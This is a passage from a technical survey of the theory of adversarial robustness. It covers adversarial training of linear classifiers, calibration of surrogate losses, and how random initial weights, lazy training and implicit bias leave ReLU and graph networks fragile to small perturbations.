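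The choice of ε also matters, because the pull weakens once the classifier withstands the attacks used in training. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.01, the classifier in the example withstands attacks of size ε after about 30 steps, but ‖α‖₁ is still about 64 and an attack ten times as large still succeeds easily. After those 30 steps, q shrinks roughly as 1/t, so the largest starting weight, about 0.04, needs more than 100 million steps to reach zero, compared with about 100 steps when ε = 0.1.

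Under ℓ2 attack the pull is proportional to the weights. Each step multiplies α by 1 − ηεq/‖w‖₂, so the off-subspace weights shrink together and do not oscillate at ordinary step sizes. On separable data with best ℓ2 margin γ > ε, the length of w grows late in training by about ηq(γ − ε) per step. Combining the two rates gives

‖α‖₂ ∝ ‖w‖₂^(−ε/(γ − ε)).

For ε = γ/2, the off-subspace weights halve each time ‖w‖₂ doubles. In ordinary training, they stay the same size and become a smaller share of w only because ‖w‖₂ grows.

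### Polynomial and exponential step counts

Charles and colleagues asked how many steps gradient descent needs before every training input is at least ε from the boundary in ℓ2 distance. They studied logistic loss on n separable inputs of length at most 1, starting from zero. The average adversarial loss falls at a rate of about (ln t)²/t. Once it is below (ln 2)/n, no single input can have a loss above ln 2, so every worst-case margin is non-negative and the target is met. For any exponent a > 1, this happens by step

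(n / (η(γ − ε)² ln 2))^a,

or by a constant that depends only on a, if that is larger. The theorem also limits the step size, roughly in proportion to γ − ε when ε is close to γ. With the largest step size it allows, the count therefore grows more like (γ − ε)⁻³ than the (γ − ε)⁻² that Charles and colleagues quote. Either way it is polynomial.

For ordinary training they give an exponential lower bound, from a single input x = (1, 0) with label +1 and starting weights (0, c). The printed theorem puts the ℓ2 margin below ε at every step before exp(c/(1 − ε)). This is false. With c = 1 and ε = 0.5, the margin should stay below 0.5 until step 7, but it is already 0.66 after two steps. The last inequality in the proof points the wrong way. The steps before it do establish a correct version, in which the margin stays below ε as long as

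t + 1 < exp(εc / √(1 − ε²)).

For c = 10 and ε = 0.9 this is still more than 900 million steps.

The second coordinate in this example is unused, and c is an off-subspace starting weight. Ordinary gradient descent from zero would reach the largest possible margin in its first step. The two theorems therefore differ in starting point as well as loss, so they do not by themselves show that adversarial training is exponentially faster. A comparison from the same start still favours adversarial training. While the worst-case margin is negative, q is at least 1/2, so with η = 1 the first weight gains at least (1 − ε²)/2 per step and the second only shrinks. From (0, 10) with ε = 0.9, adversarial training reaches the target in at most about 220 steps.

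In their experiments, Charles and colleagues also started adversarial and ordinary training from the same weights. One data set had 50 points from each of two unit circles centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), plus the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and training started from (0, 1). The other contained two separable iris species, and the starting weights were drawn from a standard normal distribution. On both data sets, adversarial training reached a margin of ε quickly and then slowed down, while ordinary training took much longer to reach a given margin. Adversarial training even reduced the ordinary loss faster.

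Without gradient steps, training on adversarial examples may not produce a large margin in a reasonable number of rounds. Charles and colleagues studied a procedure that adds new adversarial examples to the training set in each round, then replaces the classifier with any linear classifier that labels the whole set correctly. They proved that an unlucky choice of classifiers can keep the margin small for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension. In their construction, each new classifier has a small weight in the useful direction and a large one in some other direction. In high dimension, exponentially many other directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the examples built against one classifier do not rule out the next. The update rule causes this failure, since every classifier in the sequence has zero 0-1 loss on all the data it has been given.

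### The robust maximum-margin direction

On separable data, ordinary training from any start approaches the maximum-margin direction. Li and colleagues found the corresponding limit for adversarial training with a budget that some linear classifier can withstand. It is the unit vector, in Euclidean length, that maximises

minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁,

the smallest worst-case margin. Equivalently, it is the ordinary maximum-margin direction for a data set in which a box of half-width ε replaces each input. For ℓ2 attacks the subtracted term is ε‖w‖₂, which is the same for every unit vector, so the limit is the ordinary maximum-margin direction.

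*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the solution for a single training input in closed form. Each weight has the sign of its coordinate and a magnitude proportional to |xⱼ| − ε, or is zero if that difference is negative. The table applies this to the earlier input with one coordinate of 1 and 10,000 coordinates of 0.01.

| ε in training | Limiting direction | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
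|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.01, …, 0.01) | 0.020 | 1.41 |
| 0.005 | (0.995, 0.005, …, 0.005) | 0.029 | 1.34 |
| 0.009 | (0.991, 0.001, …, 0.001) | 0.099 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 or more, below 1 | (1, 0, …, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The classifier is always robust to perturbations of the size ε used in training, and in this case it is robust to much larger ones. Adversarial training with gradient descent produces the same classifier as coordinate descent without adversarial examples, provided that ε is at least as large as the weak coordinates.

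Convergence to this direction is slow. Li and colleagues proved that one minus the cosine of the angle to the limiting direction shrinks as log n/log t when training starts at zero and the step size stays below a bound that falls exponentially in √d. Feng and Paudice allow any constant step size and bound the distance between the normalised weights and the limiting direction by a multiple of ln ln t/ln t, compared with 1/√(ln t) in the earlier result. They assume a zero start for simplicity, but their proof extends to any fixed start.

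They also give a data set on which this rate is exact, with inputs (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labeled +1, and ε = 1/4. When both weights are positive, the worst perturbation moves the inputs to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), and the robust maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Both inputs increase the first weight, which grows as 4 ln t. Only the second input increases the second weight, and its effect shrinks as that weight grows because its margin also grows. The slope of the loss on that input is about e^(−w₂/4)/t up to a constant factor, so the second weight grows as 4 ln ln t. The ratio of the second weight to the first is therefore about ln ln t/ln t, which is 0.19 at a million steps and 0.12 at a trillion.

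For ℓ2 attacks, Li and colleagues showed that if ε approaches γ at the right rate as the planned number of steps T increases, one minus the cosine falls as log T/√T, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. Setting ε this way requires knowing γ in advance. The proof also assumes that training starts from zero and that the support vectors span the whole input space, which rules out data in a subspace. It therefore does not establish how fast random off-subspace weights disappear.

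### Oscillation that outlasts the training budget

With ordinary logistic loss on separable data, large constant step sizes can make the loss rise and fall at first, but eventually it only falls. A step size proportional to the number of steps T improves the final loss from about 1/T to about 1/T². Feng and Paudice restated these earlier results and proved that neither guarantee holds for ℓ∞ adversarial training.

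For any ε below 2 and any T above 64/ε, there is a data set on which the adversarial loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss rises at infinitely many steps. The data set has one input, with a first coordinate of 2 and 16T⁴ further coordinates of size 1/(4T²). The input's Euclidean length is √5 for every T.

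The small coordinates are far below ε, so a classifier robust to the attack should ignore them. Gradient descent from zero gives each of them a small positive weight in the first step. The adversary's perturbations then push these weights past zero, and they oscillate as the unused weights did in the earlier example. For large enough step sizes, the first coordinate adds at most 4ηT to the worst-case margin within the budget, while the small ones together subtract at least ηεT²/2. With T = 100 and ε = 1, the first coordinate adds at most 400η and the small ones subtract at least 5,000η.

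This worst case is extreme, since the input has 1.6 billion small coordinates for T = 100. On any fixed data set that some linear classifier can label correctly under all allowed perturbations, the adversarial loss still goes to zero at a rate of about 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem rules out a single bound on the number of steps for all such data sets with the same input length and robust margin.

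The loss function is not the cause here either, since its infimum is zero and the loss approaches it as the weights move in the direction (1, 0, …, 0). A proximal update leaves a weight at zero when the pull towards zero is stronger than the push from the data. In this example, it would keep every small weight at zero, and the first weight would then grow as in one-dimensional logistic regression.

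### Calibration for the adversarial 0-1 loss

Minimising a surrogate loss perfectly does not help if the minimiser is the wrong classifier. For the ordinary 0-1 loss, calibration prevents this when the minimum is taken over all measurable functions. Han Bao, Clayton Scott and Masashi Sugiyama proved that no convex loss is calibrated for the adversarial 0-1 loss of linear models. Their original 2020 paper used a wrong definition of calibration, but they repaired the proof in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), and the negative result still holds.

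They consider ℓ2 attacks and weight vectors of length 1, so that the score of an input equals its signed distance from the boundary. The adversarial 0-1 loss is then 1 if y w·x ≤ ε and 0 otherwise, which is the ordinary 0-1 loss shifted by ε. Let p be the probability of label +1 at some input, and let a be its score. The expected adversarial 0-1 loss there is

- 1 if |a| ≤ ε, because the adversary can make the prediction wrong for either label;
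- 1 − p if a > ε;
- p if a < −ε.

For p = 1/2, every score outside the band from −ε to ε has a loss of 1/2, and every score inside it has a loss of 1. But a score of zero, which is inside the band, always minimises the expected loss for a convex surrogate φ, because convexity ensures that ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a) is never less than φ(0). This remains true when adversarial training shifts the surrogate by ε, since φ(a − ε) is still convex in a.

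The conflict extends to values of p near 1/2. Expected logistic loss is lowest when the score equals log(p/(1 − p)). For ε = 0.1, this score lies inside the band when p is between about 0.475 and 0.525. For p = 0.7, the best score is 0.85, well outside the band. Consistent with this, Bao and colleagues found that convex losses can be calibrated under Massart's noise condition, which keeps p at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

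They also characterise a class of nonconvex losses that are calibrated, including a shifted version of the ramp loss, which is a hinge loss capped at a maximum value. In a two-dimensional illustration with ε = 0.1, the best linear classifier under the ramp loss left 1.2% of inputs within reach of the adversary. The best one under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% within reach but made fewer errors on unperturbed inputs.

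The failure also occurs with nonlinear models. Suppose that all inputs lie in a ball of radius ε/2 and that their labels are coin flips. A constant classifier has a label-based adversarial risk of 1/2, the lowest possible. A classifier that assigns a score of 0.01 to half of the ball and −0.01 to the other half has an adversarial risk of 1, because an adversary can move any input from one half to the other. But its adversarial logistic loss is 0.698, against a minimum of 0.693, and smaller scores bring the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum. The surrogate loss can therefore approach its minimum while the adversarial risk stays at 1.

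In this example, the problem comes from the zero threshold, not the scores, and choosing the threshold after training solves it. If the classifier answers +1 only for scores above 0.02, it always answers −1, and its adversarial risk is 1/2.

The example also has two equally good classifiers, always +1 and always −1, and a mixture of them performs very badly. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* shows more generally that, under mild assumptions on the data, a convex loss leads to the lowest adversarial risk exactly when the best classifier under attack is unique in a suitable sense.

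### Data for which a convex loss is good enough

A loss that is not calibrated fails for some distribution but can still work for others, including the two-class Gaussian model. Under ℓ∞ attack, the worst-case margin of a linear classifier in this model is Gaussian with mean w·w∗ − ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. Among weight vectors of a given length, a higher mean lowers both the adversarial risk and the expected value of any decreasing surrogate. The same direction therefore minimises both, as long as some direction has a positive mean. That direction is the soft-thresholded class mean, which Dobriban and colleagues showed to be the best linear classifier under attack.

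In this model, inputs near the boundary have p close to 1/2, so Massart's condition fails, as does calibration at those inputs. Minimising the convex loss still gives the best linear classifier, because the shape of the whole distribution determines the classifier's direction. In the earlier Gaussian example with 10,000 weak coordinates, minimising the expected adversarial logistic loss with ε = 0.02 would give a classifier with zero weight on those coordinates.

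The same calculation applies to the setting of the fragility theorem, where only k coordinates contain noise. The off-subspace weights lower the mean by ε‖α‖₁ and do not change the standard deviation, so the minimiser has α = 0. The fragility in this setting comes only from the random start, and adversarial training with a convex loss removes it.

Suggala and colleagues gave conditions that do not depend on a Gaussian model, for classifiers chosen from all measurable functions. They studied the objective

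ordinary loss + λ × (loss that the adversary adds),

where λ = 1 gives the usual adversarial training. Their Theorem 1 is the result, mentioned earlier, that the adversarial term costs no accuracy under the reference-based definition when the reference is a most accurate classifier. It holds for any λ ≥ 0 with the 0-1 loss, and also with logistic loss if p stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2, which is again Massart's condition.

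When the data lie in a subspace, many classifiers are equally accurate, and any of them minimises the objective when λ = 0. With the 0-1 loss and λ > 0, only those with zero reference-based risk remain minimisers, because the reference achieves both the lowest error and zero adversarial risk. This objective is difficult to use in practice because it requires the reference's output at points where there are no data.

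Theorems 2 and 3 drop the requirement that the perturbation leave the reference's answer unchanged. Theorem 2 compares the perturbed prediction with the reference's answer on the original input, and Theorem 3 compares it with the observed label, as ordinary adversarial training does. Both theorems need a margin condition, which requires that some most accurate classifier has, with probability 1, an answer that no perturbation of size ε or less changes. Under this condition and the same condition on p, every minimiser of the logistic objective is as accurate as possible, so using a convex loss does not reduce accuracy. In the earlier two-squares example, the margin condition fails when ε > 1.

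Theorem 4 concerns data on which none of the most accurate classifiers satisfies the margin condition. On such data, once λ is large enough, the minimisers of the 0-1 objective are no longer the most accurate classifiers. A convex surrogate cannot be the cause of this loss of accuracy, because the theorem is about the 0-1 loss itself.

A constant classifier shows why λ has to be large. Its predictions never change, so an attack adds nothing to its loss. In the Gaussian model with ‖w∗‖₂ = 2 and σ = 1, an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 raises the error of the most accurate classifier from 2.3% to 6.7%. The constant classifier has an error of 50% with or without the attack, so its objective is lower only when λ exceeds about 11. At λ = 1, the most accurate classifier in this model is also the most robust, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. The theorem therefore does not imply that ordinary adversarial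 training loses accuracy whenever the margin condition fails. It can lose accuracy at λ = 1 on other data, as with the weak coordinates under ℓ∞ attack.

### Mislabelled inputs far from the boundary

The theorems of Suggala and colleagues allow any measurable function, but linear classifiers are a much more restricted class. A surrogate is consistent for a class if minimising it over that class also minimises the target loss over that class. Bao and colleagues originally stated that calibration always implies consistency, but withdrew the statement in a corrigendum. Calibration concerns the best score at each input separately, and a single linear classifier may not be able to produce all of those scores.

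A one-dimensional example shows how much the two can differ. In it, 90% of inputs are at +1 or −1 and have the label that matches their sign. The other 10% are at +20 or −20 and have the opposite label. Each input determines its label, so Massart's condition holds. With ε = 0.5, any positive weight classifies the 90% correctly under every attack, so its adversarial risk is 10%. Any negative weight has an adversarial risk of 90%.

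The adversarial logistic loss has its minimum at a negative weight. Starting from zero, increasing the weight raises the loss at a rate of 0.8, because the distant inputs strongly influence the gradient. Decreasing the weight lowers the loss at a rate of 0.3. Ordinary logistic loss has the same defect here, so the adversary does not cause it. A convex, decreasing loss has to keep growing as the margin becomes more negative, so a few distant misclassified inputs can outweigh many nearby inputs that are classified correctly.

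A bounded loss such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^z) limits how much each input can contribute. Evaluated at the worst-case margin, it approaches 0.1 for large positive weights and 0.9 for large negative ones, so its lowest values are at weights with the correct sign, whereas the convex loss has its only minimum in the wrong place. But gradient descent from a small initial weight does not reach those values. At zero the loss is 0.5 and the distant inputs still dominate the slope, so the weight becomes negative and stops at a local minimum near −0.07, where the loss is 0.494 and the adversarial risk is 90%. Starting from a large positive weight would avoid this local minimum, but choosing that start requires knowing the correct sign in advance.

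## Two-layer networks and other trained models

In a network with a hidden layer, the loss is not convex in the weights, even when the surrogate is a convex function of the score. The proof that gradient descent leaves the weights off the data subspace at their starting values does not use convexity, so it also applies to the first layer of a network. However, convexity is needed in the proof that the weights on the data subspace reach the same limit from every start. In a network, the initialisation scale can therefore affect the final weights on the data subspace as well as those off it.

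### The untrained part of the first layer

Melamed and colleagues studied a two-layer ReLU network with H hidden neurons and the score

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

Each first-layer weight vector wᵢ starts with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d. Each output weight uᵢ is +1/√H or −1/√H at random and stays fixed, while gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent trains the first layer on logistic loss. A neuron is active at x if wᵢ·x is positive. For one training input, the gradient with respect to an active neuron's weights is

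φ′(y N(x)) y uᵢ x,

and for an inactive neuron it is zero. In both cases it is a multiple of x, so, as in a linear classifier, the part of wᵢ orthogonal to the data subspace, αᵢ, never changes.

The argument also applies to fully connected networks with more layers or trainable output weights, because each first-layer neuron's gradient is still a multiple of the input. It does not directly apply to convolutional layers, whose updates combine patches of an image instead of whole images.

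Near a given input x in the subspace, the network is a linear function whose off-subspace weight vector is the sum of uᵢαᵢ over the active neurons. Which neurons are active depends only on the parts of the weights inside the subspace, and the αᵢ have no influence on how those parts train. Even after training, the sum is therefore a sum of independent Gaussian vectors. With A active neurons and m = d − k off-subspace dimensions, its length is close to √(Am/(Hd)). Theorem 4.1 of Melamed and colleagues gives the lower bound

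√(Am / (2Hd)),

which holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/16).

The off-subspace weights of a linear classifier with the same starting variance have length √(m/d). So a network with half its neurons active is about 71% as sensitive to off-subspace perturbations as the linear classifier, whatever the network's width.

### One direction for every input

A large gradient does not prove that a small attack exists, because a perturbation can switch neurons on or off and so change the gradient. Theorem 5.1 deals with this by choosing a direction that does not depend on the input:

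z ∝ Σ αᵢ (over neurons with uᵢ < 0) − Σ αᵢ (over neurons with uᵢ > 0).

Adding z changes the input to neuron i by αᵢ·z. The main part of this change is proportional to ‖αᵢ‖₂², which is about m/d. This part is positive for neurons with negative output weights and negative for the others. Overlaps with the other neurons' vectors contribute terms of order √(mH)/d, which are comparatively small when m is much larger than H. Adding z therefore lowers the score, and subtracting it raises the score.

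Let A′ be the number of neurons that are active at x and whose output weight has the opposite sign to the prediction. The proof counts only their contribution and shows that a perturbation of length at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (H/A′) · √(d/m)

flips the prediction. This applies to any input in the subspace, including ones outside the training set. The gradient would be a more efficient direction locally, but the proof could not rule out that following it activates the wrong neurons. With half the neurons active, the universal perturbation has to be only about 1.4 times as long as one along the off-subspace gradient, to first order.

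The theorem requires m ≥ 32(H − 1) log(H²d), which severely limits the width. For 28-dimensional data in 784 dimensions, it allows at most three hidden neurons. With 100,000 input coordinates, nearly all of them unused, it allows about 145. Melamed and colleagues describe the assumption as a limitation of their proof technique, and Theorem 4.1 does not require it.

The constant in the bound is also large. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have opposing output weights, the bound for 28-dimensional data in 784 dimensions is about 46|N(x)|. An input with entries of size 1 has length 28, so the bound exceeds the input's length unless the score is below about 0.6. The theorem is mainly informative in high dimensions. If m and A′ are fixed fractions of d and H, the bound for a given score stays constant while the length of the inputs grows as √d. The score grows slowly during training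 because the logistic gradient shrinks exponentially as the score increases. Melamed and colleagues estimate that after a number of steps polynomial in d, the training inputs closest to the boundary still have scores of at most order log² d.

### A smaller start

For a general initialisation scale s, Theorem 6.1 bounds the length of the off-subspace gradient from above by

s√(2Am/H).

The lower bound of Theorem 4.1 becomes half of this, so the off-subspace gradient is proportional to s, as in a linear classifier. Weight decay also shrinks the αᵢ at the same rate as in a linear classifier.

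An upper bound on the gradient at x does not limit what happens after neurons switch on. But a short calculation gives a lower bound on the size of a successful attack. An off-subspace perturbation δ changes the score by at most Σ |uᵢ| |αᵢ·δ|. The vector of output weights has length 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by the length of the vector with entries αᵢ·δ. For Gaussian αᵢ, that length is at most about s(√m + √H)‖δ‖₂. Any successful off-subspace attack therefore has a length of at least about

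|N(x)| / (s(√m + √H)).

Dividing s by 10 makes this guarantee 10 times as large if the score stays the same, as it does in a linear classifier on overlapping classes. In a network, a smaller initialization may change the scores and which neurons are active.

### Experiments on low-dimensional data

Melamed and colleagues first trained networks on data sets small enough to plot. One had seven points on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). They trained all layers of a network with 100 hidden neurons until the margin reached 0.3. With PyTorch's default initialization, the decision boundary passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. When they divided the initial weights by 3 or added an ℓ2 penalty, the boundary was much farther away. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

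They found the same pattern with 25 points on a grid in three-dimensional space. In one version, the grid lay in the plane where the third coordinate is 0.5, which does not pass through the origin. Training can change the weights on that coordinate, so the theorems do not cover this version.

A larger experiment used three-layer networks and two data sets:

- random points on a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions;
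- MNIST images projected onto their first 32 principal components.

Melamed and colleagues divided the standard starting weights of the first layer by increasing factors and attacked 200 randomly chosen points with PGD. They compared attacks within the data subspace, attacks orthogonal to it, and unrestricted attacks. Smaller starting weights increased the perturbation needed for the orthogonal and unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

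The linear formula for the ℓ2 distance, M/√(‖β‖₂² + ‖α‖₂²), predicts this pattern. Shrinking the initial weights reduces α and leaves β unchanged, so an unrestricted attack becomes harder until β dominates the denominator. These experiments are therefore good evidence that the linear mechanism also operates in networks with several trained layers. They do not show how much smaller initial weights would help on ordinary MNIST images, because the projection removed the images' slight variation outside the subspace, which would otherwise let training change the remaining weights.

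### Networks that stay close to their random start

Random starting weights can also make a network fragile when the data fill the whole input space, if training hardly moves the weights. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks with H hidden neurons, fixed output weights of ±1/√H, standard Gaussian starting weights and inputs of length 1. In what the paper calls the lazy regime, each neuron's weight vector ends within C₀/√H of its start, for some constant C₀. If all the neurons move together, these small movements can still change the score by up to C₀, which is enough to fit easy data.

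They proved that for any given input, with high probability over the random initialization, a single gradient step of length about 1/√d flips the prediction of every network in this regime. For any distribution of unit-length inputs, the label-based adversarial risk under perturbations of about this size is then at least 0.9.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model. If the weights are d independent standard Gaussian numbers and the input has length 1, the score is typically about 1 in size, while the weight vector has length about √d. The distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, or about 1/√d. For the ReLU network, Wang and colleagues showed that the score stays bounded, that the gradient has length at least √d/4, and that the gradient changes little over a distance this short.

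As in Theorem 7 of Suggala and colleagues, the fragility comes from random initial weights that survive training. In Theorem 7, they survive because the data lie in a subspace and gradient descent cannot change the weights outside it, whereas Wang and colleagues assume that training stops before the weights change much. Their theorem covers every network whose weights are close to their initial values, including any produced by adversarial training. In a linear classifier, adversarial training would remove the off-subspace weights if it could move them freely.

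The theorem requires a width between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants that Wang and colleagues leave unspecified. If those constants are 1, no width satisfies both limits until d reaches about 3 million. For images with 784 pixels (d = 784), the lower limit is about 9 million neurons and the upper limit is about 140. The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem about networks of ordinary size.

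Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden neurons to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST, with the images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. They stopped training if the weights left the lazy regime. Every network had a test error below 1%, and the smallest perturbation that changed a network's prediction shrank roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels.

They then trained networks adversarially and projected the weights back into the lazy regime after each step. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, accuracy under attack fell sharply at a perturbation length of about 5/√d and reached zero for slightly longer perturbations. With 784 pixels and perturbations of length 0.2, networks resisted every PGD attack when their weights were allowed to move slightly farther than 25/√H.

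A rough calculation gives a threshold of similar size. If half the neurons are active and each moves by C₀/√H in the direction that most increases the margin, the margin rises by C₀/2. The random weights give the network a gradient of length about √(d/2), so an attack must have length about 0.7C₀/√d to cancel that increase, or 7/√d for C₀ = 10. Letting the weights move farther makes their random part a smaller share of the total, as longer training does for a linear classifier on separable data.

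### Fragility that does not come from the start

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, found a different cause of non-robustness in two-layer ReLU networks with biases. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, under logistic or exponential loss. Once the network classifies the training set correctly, the direction of its weights converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum-margin problem. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training input a functional margin of at least 1.

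The solution has the largest ℓ2 margin for a linear classifier but not necessarily for a network, because the size of a network's weights does not determine how quickly its score changes with the input.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d perpendicular training inputs of length √d, half of them labelled +1. In their robust network, each input activates only its own neuron, and negative biases keep the other neurons far from activation. Setting the biases to zero and halving the first-layer weights leaves every margin at 1 but puts each input exactly at the activation threshold of every other neuron. A perturbation can then activate all the neurons of the opposite class at once.

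The table gives the distances for d = 784. It adds the maximum-margin linear classifier for comparison.

| Classifier | ℓ2 distance from each training input to the boundary |
|---|---|
| Maximum-margin linear classifier | 1 |
| Network without biases | 1.4 |
| Network with negative biases | 14 |

The network without biases has smaller weights, so it does better in the maximum-margin problem, but it is hardly more robust than the linear classifier.

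The theorem covers every network that meets the first-order conditions, whatever its width or starting weights. It applies to n training inputs of length √d, provided that both classes make up at least a fixed share of the data and

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. The same vector, a positive multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, then flips every training input when subtracted from those in class +1 and added to those in class −1. Its length is of order √(d/n). Networks also exist for which a successful perturbation has to be of order √d.

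This fragility resembles the off-subspace kind in that one small perturbation works for many inputs. But the perturbation is a linear combination of training inputs, so it lies inside their span, where the αᵢ have no effect. Starting from smaller weights or projecting inputs onto the data subspace would not remove it.

For d = 784, the limit on n allows 261 perpendicular inputs but only about five random ones. A corollary applies the limit only to inputs that have the smallest margin. In experiments with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues trained on up to d^1.5 random inputs until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the inputs had margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted labels of all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. These results concern training inputs with random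 labels. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proved a similar result for test inputs from well-separated clusters, on which the trained networks are accurate but not robust.

### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024) argue in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that the implicit bias depends on the architecture. In their model, the data form K tight clusters centred on perpendicular unit vectors, and each of the two classes contains several clusters. They compare two classifiers that a two-layer network can represent. One has neurons pointing along the average of each class, while the other has neurons pointing at the individual cluster centres and raises their activations to a power of at least 2.

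Both classifiers are accurate on clean inputs. With K clusters, however, an ℓ2 perturbation slightly longer than 1/√K can make the first misclassify, while the second withstands perturbations of up to almost √2/2 ≈ 0.71. The first limit is 0.32 for 10 clusters and 0.1 for 100. The maximum-margin linear classifier for these cluster centres also has its boundary at distance 1/√K, so the first network, which averages over clusters, gains no robustness from its extra flexibility. The second classifier puts the boundary halfway between clusters of opposite classes, and no classifier can withstand larger perturbations to both clusters.

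*Feature Averaging* (2024) uses its title phrase for the tendency to learn such averages, and studies it on a similar mixture of perpendicular clusters.

Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow from a small random initialization finds the first classifier with ordinary ReLU activations and the second with a modified activation they call pReLU. pReLU multiplies a neuron's ReLU response by (cos θ)^(p − 1), where θ is the angle between the neuron's weights and the input. This reduces the response to inputs that point away from the weights, so each neuron tends to turn towards a single cluster. They proved part of the conjecture for the early phase of training, with p ≥ 3 and a data set containing only the cluster centres.

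Their simulation also separates this cause of fragility from the effect of the starting weights. They trained networks with 2,000 neurons on 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, from starting weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷, so the off-subspace weights were too small to explain fragility at this scale. The ReLU networks still learned the class averages, while networks with p = 3 learned all 10 cluster centres and were much more robust.

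The support for this explanation is weaker on real images. When the task was to separate even from odd MNIST digits, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack rose with p, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than with ordinary ReLU. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so something else must explain at least part of the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that pReLU keeps the hidden features more varied.

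A later paper by Min and Vidal (2025) proves that gradient flow finds robust solutions with pReLU on clustered data, according to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026). The proof covers continuous-time training and does not establish how many steps gradient descent would need.

### Slow convergence to a robust network

Smorodinsky and colleagues showed that gradient descent can be very slow to reach the most robust boundary even when its implicit bias favours that boundary. They studied perhaps the simplest possible case, with training inputs −1 and +1, labels matching their signs, and the score

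max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The best boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both inputs. Under exponential loss, gradient descent converges to it from almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5. But the gap between the current and the best distance shrinks only as 1/ln t.

The linear mechanism explains why, even though the data leave no input dimension unused. Once each neuron is active for only one training input, the first neuron trains only on (1, 1), where the second coordinate is the constant input of the bias. Every update adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ never changes. The second neuron trains only on (−1, 1), so w₂ + b₂ never changes either. Each neuron thus has its own untrained direction, and the values left there shift the boundary, which lies at

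(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator tends to half the sum of the two fixed quantities, while the denominator grows as ln t. The boundary therefore approaches 0 only as the trained parts of the weights outgrow the untrained parts. Gradient flow follows the same equations in continuous time, so discrete steps do not cause the slow rate.

For example, let w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2, both biases be zero and the step size be 0.3. The boundary starts at 0, the best position. Training moves it to just over 0.2 within about 100 steps, because the second neuron's output starts smaller and its bias grows faster. The boundary then moves back toward 0, reaching 0.14 after 10,000 steps and 0.09 after a million. Reaching 0.01 would take more than 10⁵⁶ steps.

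The loss of robustness here is modest in practical terms. At worst, the boundary is at almost 80% of the best possible distance from the nearer input, and after a million steps it reaches 91%. Only the last few percent require exponentially many steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues calculated that, with standard random starts, the numerator tends to a value above 1 in about 10% of successful runs, so larger shifts than this are uncommon.

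They argue that convergence is unlikely to be faster in larger networks, because the same dynamics can occur in part of the network. This is plausible, but their proof covers only two neurons. With many neurons, the untrained parts could partly cancel, or they could add up to a much larger effect under ℓ∞ attack, as in high-dimensional linear classifiers.

### Initial weights in graph networks

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues tested the effect of initialisation on graph neural networks in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025). These networks classify each node of a graph by combining its features with those of its neighbours. The researchers trained two-layer networks on the citation graphs Cora and CiteSeer, drawing the starting weights from Gaussian distributions with different variances. They then applied two attacks that added or removed edges.

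The success rate, defined here as the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy under attack, rose with the starting variance. When the attacker could change 30% or 40% of the edges, the drop differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between variances. These figures do not directly give differences in accuracy under attack, because the starting variance can also affect clean accuracy.

Their theory does not establish a cause. It bounds how much an attack can change the output, with a factor for each layer of

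2^t ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W∗‖,

where t is the number of training epochs, W₀ the layer's starting weights and W∗ the local optimum that training approaches. A larger W₀ raises this bound, but a higher upper bound does not imply a more fragile network. After 100 epochs in a two-layer network, the powers of 2 alone multiply the bound by about 10⁶⁰. Ennadir and colleagues note that the base can be 1 + ηL instead of 2, where L measures the smoothness of the loss, but the bound still grows exponentially unless ηLt is small.

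The bound also grows with the number of epochs. In their experiments, accuracy under attack eventually fell as training continued, but in the long-training experiments of Haldar and colleagues it kept rising. The models, data and attacks all differed, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

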